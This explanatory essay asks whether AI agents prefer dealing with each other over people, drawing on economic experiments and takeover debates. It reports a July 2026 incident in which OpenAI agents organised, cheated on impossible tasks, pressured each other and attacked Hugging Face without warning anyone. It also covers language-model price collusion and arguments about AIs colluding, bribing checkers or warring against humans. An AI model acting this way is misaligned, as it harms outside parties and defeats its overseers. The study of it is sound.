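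The researchers attribute the failed invitations to the town's social tools, and their comparison of two models supports this. Switching models changed every economic outcome they measured, but invitations failed at nearly the same rate with both. If reluctance to talk had caused the failures, the rate would probably have varied more between models.

The town's economy provides better evidence about the agents, because they barely used some tools that worked. When tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices and wages barely moved. In another test, the researchers gave 20 agents a cash windfall. About two weeks later, the agents still had 97% of it, whereas people usually spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

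The town shows that putting many agents in one place does not by itself produce a lively market. Agents this passive would not shut people out of an economy by bargaining better with each other. But both models were small and open, with 27 billion and 20 billion parameters, and larger models have bargained actively in other experiments.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security evaluation began to cooperate. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which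 hosts AI models and datasets. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active in the group at the time quickly took part. The investigators' summary of their main findings doesn't mention any agent warning a person.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they shared the aim of passing anyway. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and several crashed or ended their runs as a result. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, who pressed agents with little budget left to volunteer. One recruiter argued that the agent had no score left to lose, while its help could save hundreds. In their reasoning, agents cited the work's value to the group and showed a general inclination to help their "peers". They also developed signals such as HOLD and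 VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, but some groups still came into conflict. Goedecke adds that agents came to fear an impostor, since anyone could post messages.

### What the incident implies about preference

The incident is strong evidence that current agents can organise on a large scale without anyone asking them to. It is much weaker evidence that they prefer AI partners, because they had no human partners to choose instead.

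The agents also had more in common than most trading partners. They ran on at least two different OpenAI models, but they belonged to one company and worked toward the same kind of result. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a group of agents that organised itself inside an evaluation as "one population with one owner", and contrasts such a group with agents that deal on behalf of different people and organisations. The phrase fits the OpenAI agents, whereas those in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments served different users and usually had no leader. A common aim and a self-appointed coordinator may explain much of the better teamwork at OpenAI.

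Goedecke thinks the agents helped each other out of self-interest, and argues that if models treated another copy's task as their own, they could escape situations in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. For now, they can fail in the same ways people do.

The volunteers are harder to explain this way, because an agent that wrecks its own run cannot use what the group learns. But many had little to lose. In an invented example, an agent with a 2% chance of passing its task could run an experiment that would end its own run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes and the volunteer would lose 0.02 of a pass. An agent that cares only about its own score would refuse, but one that values another agent's pass at 1% of its own would accept, because 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which is more than 0.02.

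An agent that cares only slightly about other agents could therefore appear to sacrifice itself. The same agent would refuse if it had a 50% chance of passing, because it would be giving up 0.5 to gain 0.03. A purchasing agent with a budget to protect has more to lose than most of the volunteers did, so it may be much less generous.

The agents' treatment of Hugging Face is more worrying. They recognised that the attack was wrong but went ahead because it might help the group. This suggests that they gave the company's interests little weight, at least compared with the chance of passing. It is unknown whether they would have spared another group of AI agents. Hugging Face was a target in the OpenAI case and never a possible partner, so the case doesn't measure how a partner's identity affects cooperation.

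Agents do sometimes ask people for help. In Anthropic's translation experiment, almost all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026) reports that in these truces the agents removed their harmful code, apologised and asked people to step in. The agents had incompatible instructions, so they needed a person to decide which version should run. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass by cheating, which a person would probably have stopped. Whether agents involve people may depend less on their attitude to people than on whether a person could help them finish the task.

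A better test would let agents choose between people and other agents as partners. Moltbook is a site where tens of thousands of AI agents post to each other. Import AI's newsletter issue about it, *Into the mist* (2026), asks what would happen if people could offer paid tasks there. Researchers could have people and agents post equally well-paid tasks, each labelled as coming from a person or an agent, and make half the labels wrong. They could then see whether agents favoured work from other agents and whether the label was the reason.

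## How people lose when machines deal with machines

Agents can harm people without preferring AI partners. Premise 4 is that deals between machines exclude people or leave them worse off, which can happen in three ways. A buyer can *pass over* a person because a machine is cheaper to deal with, as the purchasing agent did with the human sales manager. Machines can *outbid* people for something both need, such as energy or land. Agents can also *agree against* a third party, as those in Anthropic's pricing game did when they settled on minimum prices. The right remedy depends on the kind of harm. Making people cheaper to deal with would help the sales manager, but not a tenant whose landlord has found a richer tenant, or a cartel's customers.

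### Losing an order by three points

Suppose an AI buyer needs a translation that is worth 100 to its principal. A human translator charges 60, and the buyer spends another 25 on finding the translator, explaining the job, waiting and checking the result. An AI agent charges 80, but dealing with it costs only 2. The table shows what the buyer gains in each case, and in three variations.

| Seller | Price | Transaction cost | Buyer's gain |
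|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Translator | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Translator who is easier to deal with | 60 | 21 | 19 |
| Translator who charges less | 56 | 25 | 19 |
| Translator who is as easy to deal with as the agent | 60 | 2 | 38 |

The agent wins by 18 to 15. The translator would win if the transaction cost fell below 22 or the price fell below 57. Some people in this position will therefore keep their work but earn less for it, and a count of lost orders would not include their losses.

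The last row shows that this is exclusion, because the translator would win easily if both sellers cost the same to deal with. A translator who charged 85 would lose by 13 to 18 even if those costs were equal, which would be ordinary competition.

The translator's loss depends on what other work would pay. If the same hours would earn 40 elsewhere, losing the order costs the translator 20, while keeping it by cutting the price to 56 costs only 4.

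Other people may gain. If the translator gets the job, the buyer's principal gains 15 and the translator 20, or 35 in total. If the agent gets it, the buyer's principal gains 18 and the agent's owner keeps 80 minus the cost of running the agent. When that cost is 10, the total is 88, so people as a group do much better although the translator does worse. People as a group do worse only if the agent costs more than 63 to run.

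An agent that costs 10 to run could also drop its price below 40, which the translator could not match even if the two were equally easy to deal with. The translator would then lose because machines translate cheaply, and how well machines deal with each other would matter little.

### What comparative advantage promises

The standard economic reply to fears of this kind is *comparative advantage*, a principle usually credited to David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because the better one still has limited time. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend a day making computer chips or writing reports:

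| | Chips in a day | Reports in a day | Chips given up per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The AI is 1,000 times better than the person at making chips and 200 times better at writing reports. In the time it takes to write a report, the AI could make half a chip, and the person could make a tenth of one. If the AI buys a report for 0.3 chips, it saves 0.2 chips and the person earns 0.2 more than by making chips. The total gain from the trade is 0.4 chips, however they split it.

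A transaction cost above 0.4 chips ends the trade. If the AI works around the clock, it makes a chip about every 14 minutes, so six minutes of its time are worth slightly more than 0.4 chips. If briefing the person and checking the result would take that long, the AI should write the report itself. If it became twice as fast at making chips and writing reports, it would still give up half a chip to write a report and still gain 0.4 chips from the trade, but less than three minutes of briefing and checking would now cancel that gain. Progress in AI can therefore end trade with people even when it leaves their comparative advantage unchanged.

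The AI could leave briefing the person to a smaller, cheaper model and keep making chips in the meantime. Trade with people may survive if the price of such models falls faster than the value of the AI's time rises.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. The person in the example writes one report a day, and the AI will never pay more than 0.5 chips for it. If food and rent cost 0.6 chips a day, the person is better off trading but still cannot live on the income.

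The maximum gain from trade can also fall. Suppose the AI learns to write 2,000 reports a day, so that it makes 0.05 fewer chips for each report it writes. The person now has a comparative advantage in chips and should trade them for reports. But a day's trade gains at most one extra report, equivalent to 0.05 chips, so even a very small transaction cost would wipe out the gain.

Copying an AI could have a similar effect. The AI gives up half a chip for each report it writes only because its hours are limited and it could spend them making chips. If its owner can run another copy for the equivalent of 0.02 chips per report, nobody will pay a person more than that. Every copy needs hardware and electricity, so a shortage of either would make copies expensive again. But people need some of the same resources and may have to compete with AIs for them.

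### Machines that outbid people

Suppose a bakery loses money if electricity costs more than 30 cents a unit, while a nearby company that runs AI agents earns 50 cents from each unit it uses. If the local supply is fixed and the company wants all of it, the price will rise above 30 cents and the bakery will close. This can happen even if the bakery has loyal customers and has never sold anything to a machine, and lower transaction costs would not prevent it.

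Higher prices for land or energy can also make an adequate wage inadequate. In the chip example, a person who earns 0.5 chips a day can afford food and rent while they cost 0.4, but not once they cost 0.6.

Other people gain from the same rise, including those who own land or power stations. Companies can also respond by building more power stations, given a few years, but land in a particular city is much harder to add.

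Rising electricity bills are weak evidence for premise 4. Agents that trade well with each other may find more profitable uses for computing power, and their owners could then afford to pay more for electricity. But a data centre would push up the price even if its agents never communicated.

### Petrol stations that all use pricing software

The evidence on agreements against third parties is much better, because economists have studied pricing algorithms for years. Anthropic's agents used a private channel to fix their prices, but sellers can keep prices high without one. If each seller expects its rivals to match any price cut, none has much reason to cut first. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and customers pay the higher prices without having any part in the arrangement.

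Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices, because they had no list of users. Stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers based their estimates on adoption at the level of a station's headquarters.

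Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. This pattern looks more like tacit collusion than better demand prediction, which should have helped stations without competitors too. A single station without the software seems to have been enough to prevent the collusion.

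That does not settle how the collusion worked. Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by two of the researchers, discusses possible collusion among the firms that adopt the software. Rivals that buy from the same supplier might coordinate through that supplier. In that case, the companies would be using the software to collude, rather than the software colluding on its own.

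### Markets with people, algorithms or both

The petrol study could not examine the algorithms because the companies keep them secret. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) built a small market where the algorithms' strategies were visible. Two or three sellers each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller if its price was 4 or less. The competitive price was 1, and a monopolist would have charged 4.

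The algorithms learned by trial and error in simulated markets against each other. Werner then chose one of the best, stopped it from learning further and had it compete with people. These were the average prices that customers paid:

| Sellers | Two-firm market | Three-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | not applicable | 2.48 |
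| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

The two-firm results match the petrol study. Prices did not differ significantly when only one seller used an algorithm, but when both did, customers paid 60% more than with two human sellers. The algorithms had less of an advantage with three firms. They charged more than inexperienced people, but by their third game, groups of three people had caught up, with an average price of 2.40.

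The algorithm charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 in the previous round, or if every seller had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1. A price cut therefore led to one round of punishment, after which the algorithm could cooperate again.

People could take advantage of this by undercutting the algorithms. A person facing two such algorithms could earn 80 per round by always charging 4 and selling to a third of the 60 customers. If they instead charged 3 while the algorithms charged 4, they would sell to all 60 and earn 180, then earn 20 by charging 1 during the punishment, for an average of 100 per round. Against a single algorithm, the same strategy earns 105 on average, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. Werner estimated that 29% of people used it by the last game, whether they faced one algorithm or two.

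### Whether a human competitor protects customers

A theoretical paper, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), concludes that a single person who sets prices by hand can bring prices down sharply. It assumes that the person learns from experience which prices pay best, and that they earned no more than the median seller while prices were high.

Real people do not always behave that way. In Werner's market with two algorithms and one person, the price averaged 2.48, well above the competitive level. About half of the people had learned to charge 4 along with the algorithms, which earned them more than competing would have, but less than the trick.

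An algorithm can help people collude. In *Hybrid collusion*, Normann and Sternberg put one algorithm in a market with two human sellers. According to Werner, it played tit for tat. Prices were higher than in markets with three human sellers, and the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its human rivals. Adding a fourth firm removed the effect on prices. Whether people knew that one seller was an algorithm made no significant difference.

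These results don't fit well with the idea that machines gain at the expense of people, because human sellers often did as well as the algorithms or better. Customers lost instead, and they also lost to human sellers, who kept prices well above 1 without help from machines.

Human control over the software may protect customers more reliably than a human competitor does. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could let a collusive algorithm set their prices, or receive its recommendations and override them. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set them without the algorithm.

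Learning algorithms are not better than people at cooperation in general, either. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of algorithms in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but never paired a person with an algorithm. With the algorithms on their standard settings, people cooperated more in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. Algorithms that experimented much more during training cooperated more than people in two versions, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but only where the rewards for cooperation were high and the game was likely to continue.

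The near-monopoly prices in Werner's two-firm market are therefore specific to that game and training method. A regulator could not infer from them that any two algorithms will collude, and would have to test the software firms actually use.

### Language models that set prices

The algorithms in those experiments needed long training and could only set prices. A language model needs no such training, and a shop could put one to work with a paragraph of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models compete over 300 rounds and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. The models saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and the instructions did not mention that the competitor was a machine.

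The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the price averaged 1.79 over the last 50 rounds. That is about 22% more than customers would have paid under competition.

The models wrote notes to themselves between rounds. In the original experiment with GPT-4, some of these notes included warnings against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, the agent set higher prices. Avoiding retaliation was therefore at least part of the reason for the high prices.

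Small changes to the instructions could also affect prices. Agents charged less when they were encouraged to try risky experiments and told that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, but they still charged more than the competitive price. Also telling them that early profits were better than late ones, which should make a price cut more tempting, had almost no effect. A shop owner could easily write a prompt that raises prices without intending it to.

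### Different models in one market

Competition between AI companies would protect customers if sellers could collude only by using the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether collusion has this limit, using cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. It measured the sellers' extra profit on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly). Four copies of Claude reached 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT gained nothing, because they raised prices so far above the monopoly level that they drove customers away.

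Mixing the models did not reduce collusion overall, although the market with one of each model scored below the average for identical models. Markets that included Gemini became more collusive, and those that included Claude less so. Gemini usually set the highest opening price, and DeepSeek and Claude then charged a few cents less and earned more. The seller that does most to raise prices may therefore profit less than the others, which would make it harder to decide who should pay a fine.

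Other results suggest that this kind of collusion breaks down more easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices ended up 22% above the competitive benchmark with two language models selling, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. When two sellers had different information, prices were only 7% above the benchmark. Language models also failed to sustain high prices against sellers that used the older kind of learning algorithm.

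Lee found strong collusion with four sellers, while this study found much less. The two use different measures, so it is hard to judge how much they disagree, but some of the difference could come from how a company sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every round after reading the full history of their rival's prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other if they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds.

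Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Bichler and colleagues all ran their markets without human sellers. A person selling against a group of language models might undercut them and bring prices down, as the theory predicts, or might charge only a few cents less than the leader, as DeepSeek did. In the second case, customers would gain very little from the human's presence.

The law may also give customers little protection. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and sellers that only watch each other's prices have not made one. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) calls this the prevailing view among legal scholars, but argues that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between human-run companies do not apply to algorithms, so existing law can cover them.

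### People can have agents too

The main reply to premise 4 is that AI agents act for people, so if agents are cheap to deal with, the people who use them can be too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes this case at length. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that transaction costs explain much of how companies and markets are organised. Many of these costs are for human labour, and agents could do the same work very cheaply.

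Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could make up for a person's lack of experience. Someone who buys a home once a decade usually faces professionals who do it every day, but an agent could draw on millions of transactions. Agents would also make some deals worthwhile that nobody would otherwise attempt, such as asking dozens of tradespeople to quote for a small repair.

The reply works well for the translator. Suppose the transaction cost of 25 consists of 10 for finding the translator and getting a quote, 8 for slow replies and 7 for checking the finished work. An agent that answers enquiries for the translator might cut the first two items from a combined 18 to 2. The transaction cost would then be 9, and the buyer would gain 31 from hiring the translator, compared with 18 from the AI seller. The translator could raise the price by up to 13 to pay for the agent and still match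 or beat the AI seller's offer.

An agent helps less when the delay comes from the work itself. If most of the 25 were the cost of waiting for a person to translate the document, faster email replies would not save the order. An agent also helps less with a buyer's doubts about the quality of human work, though it could at least pass on a record of past jobs.

Agents can also represent some people more easily than others. Shahidi and colleagues compare a home seller, who mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, with a home buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbourhood's schools. A translator with a minimum price and a list of suitable subjects is more like the seller, while a worker choosing between jobs is more like the buyer, so an agent is more likely to get the worker's choice wrong.

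Some buyers may not want a cheaper deal because they enjoy the dealing itself. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025), a talk on the same research, mentions as an example an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes. People who value this will keep some human sellers in business, but an AI purchasing agent will not value it unless its principal does.

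### Who still loses

Agents are much less useful against collusion than against high transaction costs. A shopper's agent can compare every seller in seconds, but in Werner's two-firm market with only algorithms, it would find two prices close to 4. It could help only if there were a cheaper seller or the high prices attracted one.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents may cause congestion and make prices harder to compare, and that the overall result can be poor even when each person's decision to use an agent is sensible. For example, a job applicant whose agent can apply to 500 employers has a better chance than one who applies to five by hand. But if every applicant has such an agent, employers receive far more applications for the same jobs, and nobody's chances improve much.

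People without an agent may end up worse off than they were before anyone had one. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on a phone line that 100 suppliers use, or $10 per supplier. If 80 of them switch to agents, the cost rises to $50 for each remaining supplier, and the company may close the line. The other 20 would then find it harder to sell to the company, even though they had done nothing differently.

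Someone with a weak agent may keep the work but lose most of the gain. When the translator uses an agent, dealing with them costs the buyer 9, so the buyer does at least as well as with the AI seller at any price up to 73. The translator would accept 40, which leaves 33 to bargain over. In Anthropic's office market, running on a stronger model was enough for an agent to get better prices. If the buyer's agent has that advantage here, the price might end up at 45. The translator would then gain 5, where a better agent might have secured 30.

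A capable agent can also serve someone other than its user. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a user may have no way to tell whether an agent found the best offer or had an incentive to promote sponsored products. A marketplace that gives translators free agents but earns its money from buyers would have an obvious reason to let the price drift towards 40.

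Even a perfect agent could not get a buyer to pay more than the work is worth to that buyer. In the chip example, the agent might remove the transaction cost and persuade the AI to pay the full 0.5 chips that the report is worth to it. The person still could not afford a day's food and rent, which cost 0.6 chips, and would need income from something other than work, such as savings, property or public support.

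## Whether AI systems would form coalitions against people

Premise 5 is that people lose influence over their future once machines deal with each other on a large enough scale. This would be deliberate if AI systems agreed among themselves to take control. Nobody can test this directly, because it concerns systems far more capable than today's. The debate therefore relies on analogies, game theory and research on the causes of war.

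### Yudkowsky's two predictions

In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a world with humanity and 20 superintelligent systems that have different goals. He says the natural outcome is for the systems to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join their agreement.

Point 35 is about the common safety proposal of having one AI check another's work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while its checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. It wouldn't need to know what the checker wants, because half a universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker would have to be able to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks no human-level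 intelligence could do. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this new system will divide the universe between them.

Both points assume that the AIs can verify each other's promises, and it is unclear how well they could do this with large neural networks. Both also assume that none of the AIs cares about people. If one of the 20 did, and they merged, the resulting system would give some weight to people's welfare.

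### Alliances that need only frequent contact

Ruthenis's version of the argument requires only frequent contact among the powerful. In the example, two rival industrial nations want to colonise a pre-industrial tribe's land, and they hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the local resources and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The nation finds the offer attractive and goes away to consider it. Before it next meets the tribe, it meets its rival many times to argue about territory and trade, and it hints at the offer to win one of these arguments. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful. It then proposes something better than the tribe could, and the two nations settle before the tribe's next meeting.

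Two nations can leave a tribe worse off without being loyal to each other, because each meeting is a chance to improve a deal and the tribe is absent from most meetings. The comparison may not hold for AIs and people, since the nations have something to agree on, such as a trade treaty, and rival AIs might not.

Preventing AIs from talking to each other might not stop them from coordinating. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms, while a third, whom they barely know, tells a story that doesn't match. If superintelligences come to reason in similar ways, they might guess each other's plans just as easily. This argument is more speculative than the one from frequent contact. AIs could also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict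 each other.

### Tigers, colonies and cats

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post gives a series of historical analogies. A tiger that attacks one hunter-gatherer faces the whole band. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village are pursued by professional soldiers, equipped by thousands of farmers working together. European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world between them. The commenter says a Native American who expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would have been "disastrously wrong".

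These cases all come from conflicts that the better-organised side won. In other conflicts, the weaker side found an ally. France joined the American colonies against Britain in 1778, and the colonies became independent. The Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its autonomy for decades by playing Britain and France against each other, but its position weakened after France gave up Canada in 1763. Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies but had to give up territory to both.

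In each of these cases, the weaker side had something a stronger side wanted, such as soldiers or a useful location, and it did best while its powerful neighbours remained rivals. The tiger had nothing to offer and could not negotiate. Which analogy fits AI therefore depends partly on how long people have something AI systems need.

McCluskey's analogies are less violent. Cats get people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care, but people also cooperate to neuter cats, and cats have no say in it. The Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology, have given up most large-scale organisation, but they still negotiate lower medical fees because doctors can trust them not to sue. A group that organises less well can therefore be better at keeping promises. However, McCluskey calls the Amish position fairly tenuous, since they thrive in North America but could not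 keep their culture going in Europe.

### A game with two AIs and a human

An invented game illustrates how much depends on what people can offer. Two AIs, A and B, can make a deal with each other and share 98, or either can make a deal with a human, H, and share an amount *v*. A three-way deal is worth no more than the best two-way deal, and anyone left out gets nothing.

Suppose *v* is 80. In the table, both parties to each new deal do better than they did under the previous one.

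| New deal | A gets | B gets | H gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split evenly | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| H tempts A away | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B wins A back | 70 | 28 | 0 |
| H tempts B away | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A wins B back | 49 | 49 | 0 |

The last row is the same as the first, so the bidding could repeat forever. A and B cannot prevent this by choosing a different split, because one of them always gets 49 or less, and H can offer that one more. H is still in a weak position. To beat an even split, H must give an AI more than 49 and keep less than 31, and H may have nothing when the bidding stops.

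If *v* is 49 or less, the human, H, cannot outbid an even split, so A and B can exclude H permanently. H may still affect how they share the 98. If *v* is 40, for example, neither AI will accept less than 40 from the other, because it could threaten to deal with H instead. H's presence then guarantees each AI at least 40, although H gets nothing.

Binding commitments can let A and B exclude H even when *v* is 80. If A and B can commit to an even split within a second, H's offer of 60 comes too late. A would prefer the 60, but waiting for it is risky because B might reach H first.

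H could respond by publishing an offer in advance, such as 50 for the first AI to accept. Any split between A and B gives one of them 49 or less, and that AI would do better to take H's offer if it trusts H to pay. If it thinks there is only a 95% chance of payment, the offer is worth 47.5 to it, which is less than 49. H could raise the offer to 60, which is worth more than 49 if the AI is at least 82% sure of being paid. People who want allies among AI systems would therefore need to make reliable promises early.

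The game is only an illustration, and it leaves out two things that could make people's position worse. A deal between two AIs collapses if one leaves, but a coalition of 20 might survive one member leaving. The AIs in the game also cannot take by force what H has.

### Whether AIs would keep a law that protects people

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether the law protects their property. If robots kept the peace with people through the same laws they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

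In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why robots might keep a law that protects people's property. Most societies could seize the property of everyone over 100, but they don't. Organising the seizure would take a lot of effort, and other groups would fear being next because one success would make another seizure easier. The victims would also have friends and business partners who could warn them and resist.

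A made-up example shows how this fear could protect people. Ten equally powerful AIs each own 10 units of property, and people own 10 units in total. If the AIs seize people's property and share it equally, each will have 11. But the seizure sets a precedent, so each AI now has some chance of losing everything later. Ignoring gains from later seizures, an AI is worse off on average if that chance exceeds about 9%. If people owned 100 units, each AI would have 20 after the seizure and could accept a risk of up to 50%. So the wealth that Hanson expects people to live on would also make them a more tempting target.

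The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines which of these protections depend on human nature. It describes law as a pact in which most of the powerful agree to side with whoever is under attack. Fear of punishment and fear of precedent could keep AIs in such a pact, but AIs might lack people's sympathy and conformity. The main danger it describes is that a clear dividing line between people and machines could let AIs treat an attack on people as a special case that put no AI at risk. In the example above, the chance of being next would then fall to almost zero, and the seizure would be worthwhile.

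According to the post, trade and friendship between people and AIs would weaken the division between the two groups, while separate laws would strengthen it. Hanson similarly recommends in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people and robots live among each other, so that many natural alliances include both. Markets that only agents can use would reduce this mixing. Excluding people from ordinary deals could therefore make a deliberate coalition more likely, even if nobody intended that effect.

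Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need such a law. Dai also argues that even if AIs never merge, their designers can try many more kinds of minds than biological evolution has, and that competition will favour the minds that coordinate well.

AIs that never merged might still replace the existing law with one that covered only themselves. Hanson's argument implies that this would be difficult, because most of the powerful would have to switch at once and anyone who suggested it too early would risk punishment. These obstacles protect people well when conspirators need months of private conversations, but they would do little if AIs can reach a secret agreement in seconds. Hanson and Dai therefore disagree mainly about how easily AIs could organise such a switch.

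The speed of progress also matters, because AIs that become powerful gradually will spend years working under human law, and their habits and contracts may come to depend on it. The standard reply is that an AI that obeys the law because it would lose a fight may stop once it would win, so good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

### Whether AIs would fight each other instead

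AIs may have trouble keeping the peace. People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a government, but a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to break a promise and escape punishment. An AI that fears betrayal might attack its rivals first. A more optimistic post, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict, or indifference. But AIs that were indifferent to people could still harm them. McCluskey points out that a large enough population of AIs could produce enough waste heat to severely limit life on Earth.

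Dai gives an example of how weak promises can lead to war. Suppose country A has a 90% chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and giving A everything on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could still go to war, which would raise B's risk of defeat to 99%, so B has good reason to refuse the roll. Countries that could bind themselves to the result would avoid the war.

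AIs that could make such promises could avoid fighting each other, but they could also ally against people more easily. If AIs couldn't make these promises, people would have a better chance of finding allies, but they might have to live through wars between very powerful machines.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies similar reasoning to a conflict between people and AIs with roughly human abilities. Suppose they are fighting over 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40 from a war, so both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 40. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely because no one has fought this kind of war before, and an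 AI's benchmark scores are a poor guide to its military strength.

A second cause of war is a shift in power. If the AIs' chance of winning were going to rise from 50% to 90% in a year, the amount people could expect to get from a war would fall from 40 units to 8. The AIs might promise not to demand more later, but people could not enforce the promise and might attack while they still had an even chance of winning.

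AIs could have trouble judging each other's strength and making binding promises to each other, as they could with people. A system that improves much faster than its rivals threatens them as well as people, so the slower systems might want human allies. If AIs could overcome both problems among themselves, though, they might settle disputes with each other that they could not settle with people.

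AIs could also be dangerous without all joining one coalition, since even poorly coordinated AIs could fight a guerrilla war. Goldstein describes how they might organise step by step, from strikes at companies that employ them to pooling money and funding a police force.

### Rights as a basis for bargains with people

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under current law, a company can delete an AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that expects this has reason to disable people first, and people who expect an attack have reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking.

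Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs contract rights would do more to keep the peace with people than a promise never to shut AIs down or a treaty in which each side agrees not to destroy the other. People could later withdraw the promise, and nobody would be left to enforce the treaty after a breach. Contract rights would allow many small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Either side could withstand being cheated once, and a side that attacked would lose all future deals. Each side would therefore do best by keeping the peace as long as it expected the other to do the same. Both could still attack out of mutual fear, but they argue that granting the rights would also signal people's peaceful intentions.

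Their model treats all AIs as a single player. They suggest this may be realistic, since copies of the first such system might have identical goals and act as one. But a model with only one AI player cannot show whether rights would help people find allies among rival AIs. In the three-player game, contract rights would make H's offer of 60 more credible, but they would also let A and B enforce a deal that excluded H. Courts could refuse to enforce such a deal, as they do with price-fixing agreements, but that would not stop AIs that could bind themselves through code.

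Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this danger. They oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might lose its incentive to keep the peace. They would also bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose by breaking these rules.

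*Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes legal rights for AIs, including ownership of their weights and the computers they run on. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to such a settlement partly because it would protect them from each other. Like Hanson's argument, this one works only if AIs cannot easily arrange the same protection without people.

### When people have little left to offer

Giving AIs rights will not prevent conflict if an AI has nothing to gain or fear from people. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, because comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile until then. The chip example in the previous section suggests that transaction costs could end trade sooner.

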